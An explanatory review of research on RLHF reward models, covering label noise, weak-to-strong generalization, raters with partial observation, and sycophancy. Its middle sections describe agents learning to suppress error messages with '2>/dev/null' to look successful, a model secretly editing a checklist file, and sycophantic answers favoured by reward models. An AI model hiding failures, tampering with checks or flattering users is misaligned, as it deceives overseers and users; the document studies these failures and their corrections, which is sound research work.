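Reward models differ in how much wrong labels affect them. Wu reversed a random share of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and used them to train two reward models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2-2B with 2 billion. The reward margin, which is the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers on test pairs, halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

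In theory, random label flips shrink the reward gaps between answers without changing their ranking, so a halved margin is less serious than it sounds. Flips at a rate $\varepsilon$ multiply a small gap by $1 - 2\varepsilon$, so the gap should halve when 25% of labels are flipped, or at a somewhat lower rate when raters strongly favour one answer. Wu's figures fall on either side of 25%.

In practice the ranking did change, because noisier labels also make the estimate of each gap less precise. The table shows Wu's results for random flips, apparently for DeBERTa.

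| Labels flipped | Fall in test accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

At 10%, about one pair in nine changed order, but accuracy fell by only about 0.9 points because most of the changes cancelled out. Judged by the test labels, roughly 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. The test labels also contain errors, so the measured loss is smaller than the true loss. If a quarter of them were wrong at random, a true loss of 1.8 points would appear as 0.9.

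*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the training labels with random ones, which would reverse about a quarter of simple two-way choices. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%, a loss of about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing. DeBERTa lost about the same share in Wu's experiment when 30% of labels were flipped. Accuracy on safety questions held up better, perhaps because their preferred answers are clearer.

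Reward models can therefore tolerate a good deal of random error, but developers may not notice how much of it their data contains. Wu could reliably detect 20% corruption by comparing a corrupted model with a clean one, which developers don't normally have. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of answers rated by language models. The bug went unnoticed for months, and correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

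Which labels were flipped mattered more than how many. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins, the signal almost disappeared, and DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed the ranking of only 23%. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to what the reward model learns, which is plausible but untested.

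The experiment probably makes indecision look more harmful than it is. A rater with no preference would choose at random and get about half of the close pairs right, whereas Wu reversed all of them. The reversal is more like the effect of a bias that leads raters to choose wrongly in every close pair, as a shared preference for confident wording might.

Scores also followed length more closely as the share of flipped labels rose to 30%. The correlation between length and reward was 0.16 with clean labels, 0.22 with 10% flipped and 0.29 with 30% flipped, then fell to 0.15 with 50% flipped. Wu's main text compares the 0.16 with a figure of 0.39 for 50% flipped, but the 0.39 is a rank correlation, which is a different measure. The 0.39 is still strange, because labels contain no information about which answer is better when half of them are flipped at random. The ordering by length must come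 from somewhere else, such as the model's pretraining.

Wu also tested the effect on best-of-n selection. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, the reward model being tested picked the one it scored highest, and a reference model trained on clean labels scored that pick. With clean labels, selection raised the reference score by 0.335. With half the labels flipped, selection brought essentially no gain over picking at random, yet the corrupted model's own score for its picks rose steadily as it chose from more answers.

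That rise is guaranteed, because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of 16, even if the scores are random numbers. A developer therefore learns nothing about quality from seeing the learned reward climb during selection. The reference score is better evidence, but it comes from a reward model fitted to the same disputed labels, and no person judged the selected answers. The paper is also a preprint by a single author, and its two reward models are far smaller than those developers typically use. The larger one tolerated more corruption, and Wu notes that even larger models might tolerate more.

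### Whether a model copies its teacher's mistakes

Because models can tolerate some noise in their labels, a capable model might become more accurate than the people who labelled its training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023) tested this using a weak model in place of the fallible human. A model at the level of GPT-4, trained only on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them, according to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). This was surprising because the training objective was to match the weak model's labels, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues also tried adding a training term that *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes as reinforcing the strong model's confidence in its own predictions.

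Later theory helps explain why the student does not just copy its teacher. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier work in which the gain arises because the student cannot fit the teacher's mistakes. Other explanations depend on how the student trains, for instance on stopping before it has absorbed all of the teacher's errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) summarises the principle that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. A less accurate teacher may therefore be preferable if the student is less able to reproduce its mistakes.

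A student model is less likely to learn the truth when its teacher is biased. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, ordinary training on biased weak labels does not converge on the truth. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers teachers that rely on misleading cues, and proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. That can help only if the student's confidence does not come from the bias.

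Burns and colleagues used models as teachers, and human mistakes may have a different pattern. Misread sentences and wrong clicks are unrelated to anything in the text, so a student model has a good chance of filtering them out. But a language model can easily represent confident wording, so a student whose raters favour it will probably learn to favour it too.

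## An agent that hides error messages from its rater

The raters described so far could mostly see the whole answer, even when they had no time to check it. People who rate AI agents often see less. An agent carries out a task in several steps, for example by running commands on a computer, and many of those steps never appear on the user's screen. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of ChatGPT users, who could rate an answer without seeing the web pages the system had read to write it. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on such ratings.

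Partial observation means the rater sees only part of what a system did or caused. The camera angle that hid the robot hand's failure is an early case. Lang and colleagues worked out what RLHF does in such cases, using examples small enough to solve by hand.

In the main example, an agent has to install the driver for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running calculations on the card. The rater sees only a log. A successful installation leaves a message in the log, and a failed one normally leaves an error. But the agent can add `2>/dev/null` to the CUDA command, which discards error messages and keeps success messages. If the log shows that the driver was installed but contains nothing about CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped after the driver or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error.

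### What training learns from the log

Call one complete run of the agent $s$, and the log it produces $O(s)$. The true return $G(s)$ is the total reward the run deserves, judged by everything that happened. The rater doesn't know which run took place, so the model gives the rater a belief, written $B(s' \mid o)$, which is the probability the rater assigns to run $s'$ after seeing log $o$. The return as it looks to the rater is the average over that belief:

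$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s)) \, G(s')$$

Two runs with the same log always have the same $G_{\text{obs}}$, however different they really were.

Lang and colleagues assume that raters choose between logs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using $G_{\text{obs}}$ as the reward. Standard RLHF applies the same formula but assumes that the rater saw everything, so it treats the log-odds of the rater's choices as differences in $G$ when they are differences in $G_{\text{obs}}$. With unlimited labels, the reward model recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to an added constant. The policy $\pi$ is then trained to maximize its average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, although the developers wanted to maximize its average true return, $J(\pi)$.

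This happens even though the rater estimates honestly. The result also applies to methods that train a policy directly on preference labels, because those methods fit the same choices.

### Two ways to look better than a better policy

A rater can misjudge a run in either direction. The overestimation error is the amount by which a run looks better than it was, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

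$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

Averaging these over the runs a policy produces gives $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy.

A policy shows deceptive inflation when it has a higher overestimation error ($\bar E^+$) than the reference policy and also looks better (a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$). "Deceptive" means only that the policy systematically creates false beliefs while pursuing some other goal, here a high score, and doesn't imply intention.

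Overjustification occurs when a policy has both a lower underestimation error $\bar E^-$ and a lower true value $J$ than the reference policy. The policy gives up some true value to make its good work visible. Lang and colleagues compare such a policy to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor describing last week's work in detail, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

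Their central result, Theorem 4.5, is that whenever standard RLHF picks the wrong policy, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided that a given run always produces the same log. These failures are measured by comparing the chosen policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, which looks best but is not, with a policy $\pi^*$ that is truly best but does not look best.

The proof is short. For any run, at least one of the two errors is zero, so the apparent return minus the true return equals $E^+ - E^-$. Averaging over runs gives

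$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

Switching from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side grows. The right side must grow equally, so overestimation rises or underestimation falls. A rise in overestimation counts as deceptive inflation because $J_{\text{obs}}$ also rises, and a fall in underestimation counts as overjustification because $J$ falls.

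This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't show how large the harm is. A developer also can't conclude that a policy is bad just because raters overestimate it. In another of the paper's examples, raters overestimate the best available policy, and in a variant of that example they underestimate a poor one.

The theorem also covers events outside the agent's control. In one example, an agent sometimes starts in a bad position by chance. It could take a detour that earns more reward but reveals the bad start to the rater. Training on $G_{\text{obs}}$ can favour skipping the detour, since the rater then can't tell a bad start from a better one. With different rewards, the agent takes a detour that earns less reward in order to reveal a lucky start.

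### How suspicious the rater has to be

In the CUDA example, installing the driver earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points if the log shows the error and $5 + r$ if the agent hides it, where $r$ is how much the rater dislikes the hiding. Let $p$ be the probability that CUDA installs successfully, and let $p_H$, the rater's suspicion, be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

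The table shows the average returns when $p$ is 50%, $p_H$ is 50% and $r$ is 1.

| Policy | True value $J$ | Apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Install the driver and stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Logging errors is the best policy, but hiding them looks better to the rater, so standard RLHF selects hiding. The rater overestimates the hiding policy by 1.5 points on average.

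More suspicion would prevent this. The two CUDA policies differ only when the installation fails. A visible failure costs 5 points. A hidden failure looks to the rater like a gamble, with probability $p_H$ of a loss of $5 + r$ and otherwise no loss at all, so its apparent cost is $p_H(5 + r)$. Hiding stops paying when

$$p_H > \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

With $r = 1$, the rater must be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure to deter the agent from hiding errors. The threshold falls to 50% when $r$ is 5 and to 10% when $r$ is 45, so raters who object more strongly to hidden failures need less suspicion to deter them. The chance of success does not affect the threshold. Lang and colleagues checked the formula by training policies with a simulated rater over a range of $r$ and $p_H$ values, and the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts.

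How suspicious a rater should be depends on what the agent does. If it always tries CUDA and hides its errors, every silent log comes from a failed attempt, and a rater who knew this would be 100% suspicious. Hiding errors would then fail for any $r$ above zero. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the rater knows exactly how the agent behaves and how its environment works, and reasons perfectly from the log, then $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ for every policy. The damage from partial observation therefore comes from mistaken expectations about the agent, and raters who see only logs have little chance to correct them.

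### When suspicion backfires

A suspicious rater also penalises an agent that has nothing to hide. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. The best policy is then to install the driver and stop, which earns 1 point. But stopping produces the same silent log as a hidden failure, and a rater with 90% suspicion values that log at −4.4 when $r$ is 1. Trying CUDA with normal logging has a true and apparent value of −2.5, so training selects it. This is overjustification, because the agent gives up true reward to look better to the rater.

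A less suspicious rater would not help. Trying CUDA and hiding errors appears better than stopping by $p(10 + p_H(5 + r))$, which is positive whenever CUDA has any chance of installing, because a hidden attempt looks the same as stopping if it fails and far better if it succeeds. Trying CUDA becomes worthwhile only once its chance of success reaches one third. If the chance is lower than that but above zero, standard RLHF never selects the best policy. It selects hidden attempts if suspicion is low and visible ones if suspicion is high.

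The paper's other main example has a similar problem. The agent installs Python and then has to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log mentions NumPy only if the installation fails. The agent can add a `--verbose` flag, which prints a long record of a successful installation, but the rater would rather not read it. The paper's formulas imply that a quiet success is worth 5 points, a verbose success $5 - r$ and a failure −1. The relevant belief is the rater's trust, the probability $p_D$ they assign to a quiet success when the log doesn't mention NumPy.

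In the next table, NumPy has a 50% chance of installing and $r$ is 1. The values exclude what the agent earns from Python.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value at 10% trust | Apparent value at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with a verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Training produces an agent that shows a verbose log if the rater's trust is below 30%, and one that skips installing NumPy but still gets credit for it if trust is higher. Quiet installation is the best policy, but training doesn't select it at any level of trust, because to the rater it looks the same as skipping NumPy when it succeeds and worse when it fails.

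The agent that skips NumPy meets the formal definitions of both deceptive inflation and overjustification. The rater slightly underestimates the quiet installation, and installing nothing removes that error. Few people would call skipping the work excessive justification, so the definition of overjustification is broader than its name suggests.

In simulations of this example, the predicted switch point was right except in four cases, where the agent kept using verbose logs after the point at which the formula predicted it would skip NumPy. These exceptions may have occurred because the reward model could only give each state a fixed reward and add these up, and in this example no such sum exactly matches the rater's scores.

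### Correcting for the rater's belief

If developers knew what the rater believed, they could correct for it. Suppose a rater with 90% trust scores the silent log 4.5 points above the value of installing Python and stopping, a value that the developers can work out from the rater's scores for other logs. The 4.5 is an average, with a 90% weight on a quiet success and a 10% weight on NumPy not being installed, which adds 0 points. Dividing 4.5 by 0.9 therefore gives 5, the true value of a quiet success. With 10% trust, the score is 0.5, and dividing by 0.1 gives 5 again. A policy trained on the corrected value installs NumPy quietly.

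This works because the other logs supply the missing value. Lang and colleagues' ambiguity theorem describes what happens in general. Let $\Gamma$ be the operation that adds up the rewards of the states in each run, and let $\mathbf{B}$ be the operation that averages the returns of runs over the rater's belief. Even with unlimited labels and a perfect model of the rater, a learner can only narrow the true return $G$ down to the set

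$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The constant $c$ is harmless. $G'$ is any change in the returns that could come from changing the rewards of states (it lies in the image of $\Gamma$) and that averages to zero for every log (it lies in the kernel of $\mathbf{B}$). The ambiguity is the set of all such changes. No number of labels can rule them out, because they would not alter any of the rater's choices.

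The CUDA example has such an ambiguity because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the trick to suppress errors. Suppose the rater considers the two cases equally likely. The rater would then make the same choices if both cases had a reward of 10 as if a success with normal logging had a reward of 0 and a success with the trick had a reward of 20, because both pairs average 10. A policy trained on the second pair would use the trick, even though the developers had modelled the rater correctly.

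Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that includes the rater's belief, in four cases with $r$ set to 1.

| Case | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the rater's belief |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA: 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA: 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Tries CUDA visibly | Stops after the driver (best) |
| NumPy: 50% chance of success, 90% trust | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly (best) |
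| NumPy: 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Installs with a verbose log | Installs quietly (best) |

The correction restored the best policy in three of the four cases and failed in the one where the agent hides its errors. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes, the CUDA case with high suspicion, to luck, because the ambiguity remained and the learner happened to settle on a harmless reward. The theory supports only the two NumPy results.

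A developer who asked raters to compare the old and new agents could also easily mistake the improved policies for worse ones. The correction changes how training uses the ratings, but the rater still sees the same logs. In each of the three successful cases, the rater would score the new policy below the old one. In the NumPy example with 90% trust, the quiet installation looks 2.75 points worse to the rater than skipping NumPy.

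The developers' estimate of the rater's belief will never be exact. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred return. How small it must be depends on the case. If the rater's true trust is 10% and the developers assume 20%, they divide 0.5 by 0.2 and value a quiet success at only 2.5, so the agent chooses the verbose log again. With these payoffs, any estimate above 12.5% leads to the same choice. If the rater's true trust is 90%, no overestimate changes the agent's choice.

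### How far the model applies

The correction requires knowing what probability the rater would assign to each possible run after seeing each possible log. The CUDA example has eight runs and five logs, so the probabilities fit in a small table. Nobody could write such a table for a log with thousands of lines, and it might differ from one rater to the next. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't form beliefs about the complete state of a computer.

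The model also assumes a single rater with no memory or mood that carries over from one comparison to the next. It allows for random changes of mind, because choices are already probabilistic, but not for learning. A rater who discovers one hidden error will probably distrust later silent logs, and a fixed $p_H$ can't represent that. The model's predictions could therefore be too pessimistic in the first CUDA case, where more suspicion would help, and too optimistic in the second, where the rater would suspect an agent that did nothing wrong.

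Theorem 4.5 requires a given run to produce the same observation every time. Log files usually meet this requirement, since a command that fails in the same way usually leaves the same message. But *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), which builds on this model, considers evaluators who lack the time and capacity to assess everything an agent did. They may skip different lines on different days, so the same run could give different observations. The ambiguity theorem would still apply, but the proof that training maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ would not.

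Lang and colleagues call their assumption about how raters choose optimistic, because real people reason less consistently. The researchers expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. One of their examples shows that the problem doesn't depend on the exact formula for raters' choices. An agent can choose a, b or c. The results of b and c look identical, but choosing c occasionally leads to a's result instead. If raters prefer how b's result looks, training selects b, which produces it every time. If they prefer how a's result looks, training selects a. Neither preference leads training to select c, even if c is by far the best option.

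The experiments used a simulated rater, with no people or language models. The rater supplied exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of runs in an example, and the learner then computed the best policy for the rewards it had inferred. Real training uses a limited number of labels and usually penalises drift from a starting model, so an agent that rarely suppresses errors at first may not end up suppressing them every time. The theory predicts the direction in which training pushes an agent, but it is a poor guide to how far a real system would move.

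Some evidence comes from systems that learn by trial and error, again with artificial evaluators. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites two experiments. In one, by Cloud and colleagues (2024), the evaluator could not tell whether the agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In the other, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), a language model altered a file without the evaluator's knowledge, so that an unfinished checklist appeared complete.

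Showing raters more is the simplest remedy when it is affordable. If the log included the commands, the rater would see the instruction to discard errors. Lang and colleagues also suggest mixing cheap ratings based on partial observations with fewer expensive ratings based on full ones. Another option is to let raters question the agent about what happened, but that only helps if its answers are reliable. Getting a model to reveal information it has about a situation its overseers can't see is a research problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which was unsolved when Lang and colleagues wrote.

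### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré's own contribution is to make the rater's belief easier to describe by assuming that the rater thinks about a few features of the agent's work instead of every state it passed through. Each feature has a weight that reflects how much the rater likes it. The rater's score is found by multiplying each weight by how strongly that feature seems to be present, then adding the results. In one example, a child rates four stories with different mixes of rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. A developer who knows how the child perceives each story can solve four equations for the four weights and then predict which other stories the child would enjoy.

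This framework also covers raters who overlook part of what they can see. Suppose a rater judges four blocks of code on security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block contains a vulnerability, but the rater believes none of them does. The scores then don't depend on how much the rater dislikes vulnerabilities. A reward function that gives points for vulnerabilities fits the feedback as well as the correct one, so a coding agent could learn to produce them.

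Adding a single block in which the rater does notice a vulnerability solves the problem. Say the rater gives that block −4 and gives 1 to the otherwise identical block whose vulnerability the rater missed. The difference, −5, is the weight of a vulnerability. The developer can then apply that weight to every vulnerability, including the missed one. The rater's mistake does no harm as long as the developer knows what the rater believed about each block.

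Knowing what a rater could plausibly care about can also help. Lang and Forré describe a hand that moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button. The rater sees the grid from below and can't tell which row the hand is in. A reward of 1 for pressing in one position and −1 for pressing in its mirror image cancels out in the rater's estimate, so the feedback can't exclude it. The developer can exclude it by assuming that mirror images deserve the same reward, and the feedback is then enough to identify the true return.

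Developers still don't have a list of the features in a rater's mind, so Lang and Forré allow an inexact model of the rater. It is good enough if it leaves no ambiguity of its own and "covers" the true model, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and feedback the true model could produce. Meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet. A richer set of features is more likely to cover the rater's, but every extra feature adds a weight for the feedback to determine, and a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one.

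They propose building the substitute from the internal representations of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. Interpretability researchers have found that simple linear maps can translate parts of these representations into features that people recognise, and the theory requires a translation of this kind. The proposal is preliminary, and they report no experiments. In the CUDA example, the foundation model would have to represent both that the installation failed and that the rater, seeing no output from it in the log, might think the agent never tried it.

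## Raters who prefer agreement, and why training amplifies it

Raters who can read the whole answer may still reward the wrong thing, for example by favouring answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) investigated whether this preference helps to cause sycophancy in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants were more positive about an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

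Human feedback had shaped all five assistants, but so had pretraining and other fine-tuning. The researchers therefore examined the labels themselves to find out what the feedback rewarded.

### What predicts a rater's choice

They sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's views. Each comparison became a number $\phi$, which was +1 if answer A had more of the feature, −1 if B did and 0 if they were equal. A regression then estimated how strongly each feature predicts the rater's choice:

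$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the weight of feature $i$, and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. The regression starts by assuming that all weights are close to zero, so a feature gets a large weight only if many labels support it. It predicted 71.3% of raters' choices on pairs held back for testing, close to the 72% predicted by a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

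A single feature of an answer changed its chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56% if the two answers were otherwise equal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 56% chance corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of preference, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthful answers also did better.

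The analysis probably somewhat overstates how much agreement matters. The published effect combines agreement with the user's stated views and agreement with their implied views, because the researchers could not estimate the two reliably on their own, but it is compared with the effects of single features. The question given to GPT-4 also grouped the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs" together, so suggesting a meatless recipe to a vegetarian could count as agreement even though it isn't sycophantic.

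### When the user deserves agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate deserved from undeserved agreement. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid, then rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. In a check on 299 answers, its judgments matched those of the human majority 92% of the time. The researchers applied this method to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes and Community Alignment, a set of comparisons by annotators in five countries.

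| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. These figures do not adjust for other qualities, so in some cases the more agreeable answer may have won because it was better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets.

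According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the preference for agreement is often largest where agreement is appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF, where the more agreeable answer led by 14.5 points on valid factual claims and 3.4 points on invalid claims about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, however, its lead was larger on invalid claims about morals or relationships (23.4 points, the largest figure in the paper's main comparison) than on valid factual claims (14.2 points). In Community Alignment, the more agreeable answer trailed by 2.3 points on invalid claims about morals or relationships.

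If most users in a dataset are right, raters who reward agreement are judging well, but a reward model trained on their ratings may learn that agreement is good in general and reward it even when the user is wrong. That would be a prediction error by the reward model, with no rater at fault. The researchers raise this possibility but could not test it because they did not train a model on the preference labels.

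### Well-written defences of false beliefs

To see what happens when the user is definitely wrong, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, from "climate change is a hoax" to the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. They sorted these into eight levels of difficulty, using the probability Claude 2 assigned to each one. Each test prompt stated a misconception and asked for a comment. Some answers were bare corrections, such as "I don't think that's right", and others explained the mistake. To get sycophantic answers, the researchers instructed a model to deceive people and used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts.

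The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a one-sentence correction without reasons 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because a correction without reasons is a poor answer even when it is right. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, although the sycophantic answers were selected from 4,096 attempts and the paper describes no similar selection for the corrections.

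Five crowdworkers compared each sycophantic answer with an explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user who held the false belief, and they had instructions not to look anything up. The experiment therefore tested whether outsiders can recognise a persuasive falsehood, but not whether people like to hear that they are right.

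The hardest level may also include true statements mislabeled as misconceptions. An author checked the model-written misconceptions using web searches and GPT-4, but according to the paper, a few could still be true. Difficulty depended on how probable Claude 2 rated each statement, so any true ones would tend to be among the hardest. One statement at that level is "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", which a reasonable rater could defend.

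### Fooled raters and knowing raters

A rater may choose an agreeable wrong answer because they can't tell it's wrong. Another rater may notice the mistake and choose the answer anyway because it is kinder to the user. Only the first rater is fooled, but both leave the same label, so a reward model fitted to their choices raises its score for agreement equally in both cases.

More time, better explanations or a search engine would help raters who can't spot a mistake. Raters who recognize the mistake and still choose the answer that agrees with the user need different instructions or a different idea of the job. As with preferences for style, telling raters the facts and seeing whether they change their choices would distinguish the two groups. Sharma and colleagues gave their crowdworkers little chance to check the facts, so many who chose the sycophantic answer were probably fooled. Their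 analysis of HH-RLHF cannot distinguish the groups, since it estimates the effect of agreement without measuring what raters knew.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, similarly distinguish raters who like a supportive answer from raters who share the user's misconception. The second kind should be most common when people rate answers to their own prompts, as with the ChatGPT users whose ratings fed into the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The researchers therefore conjecture that training on people's ratings of answers to their own prompts produces more sycophancy than training on independent ratings. Chatbot Arena's voters also rate answers to their own prompts, and their strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. But the three datasets in the table differ in too many other ways to test it.

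### How a small gap grows

The same paper works out what training does with a reward that favours agreement. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of optimisation, which is one divided by the price of drift $\lambda$. As before, the ideal trained policy reweights each answer $y$ by $e^{\beta r(y)}$. If $g(y)$ measures some behaviour, its average then changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}$$

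When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change is approximately $\beta \, \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g, r)$. Training therefore changes how common a behaviour is roughly in proportion to its covariance with the learned reward among the starting model's answers. If answers that show the behaviour tend to score higher, training makes it more common, regardless of why they score higher.

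For sycophancy, let $g$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the belief. Let $p$ be the starting model's probability of agreeing, and $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers. The covariance is $p\bar r_1 - p\left(p\bar r_1 + (1-p)\bar r_0\right)$, which simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g, r) = p(1-p)(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

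Suppose a model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time, and the reward for every agreeing answer is exactly 0.5 higher than for every correction. With that gap, raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. The covariance between agreement and reward is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.105$. The exact probability of agreement after training is $0.3e^{0.5\beta} / (0.3e^{0.5\beta} + 0.7)$.

| Optimisation strength $\beta$ | First-order estimate | Exact probability of agreement |
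|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.414 |
| 4 | 0.720 | 0.760 |
| 10 | 1.350 | 0.985 |

The estimate is good for gentle training but useless for strong training, where it exceeds 1. At strength 4, raters who choose the agreeable answer 62% of the time produce a model that agrees 76% of the time. The smaller gap of 0.24, the most that one feature was worth in HH-RLHF, would raise agreement from 30% to 53% at strength 4 and to 83% at strength 10. This assumes the two answers are otherwise equal, but raters also reward a correction for being true.

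The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the starting model is undecided and close to zero when it nearly always does the same thing. Shapira and colleagues' conclusion that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively immune holds only while optimisation is weak. With a reward gap of 0.5, a model that initially agrees 1% of the time agrees 1.6% of the time at optimisation strength 1 and 60% of the time at strength 10.

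Rewards also vary within each group, and strong optimisation favours the group with the best outliers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher among agreeing answers than among corrections, and a few very high scores can dominate that average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while one correction in 20 scores 2 and the rest score 0. Agreeing answers then have an average reward of 1, compared with 0.1 for corrections. Starting from 30%, agreement rises to 47% at $\beta = 1$ but falls to 13% at $\beta = 4$, because the policy has moved towards the corrections that score 2. A few very high-scoring sycophantic answers could have the opposite effect.

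### When rater bias produces a gap

The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, since comparisons within a group say nothing directly about which group is better. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias on a prompt as the average log-odds of their choices over such mixed pairs:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

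Here $y_1$ is a random agreeing answer and $y_0$ is a random correction, both drawn from the starting model. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and there are unlimited labels, the gap in average reward $\bar r_1 - \bar r_0$ equals $B$ exactly.

$B$ can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers beat every correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 = -0.09$. The learned reward is therefore lower on average for agreeing answers than for corrections, and light training on that reward makes agreement less frequent.

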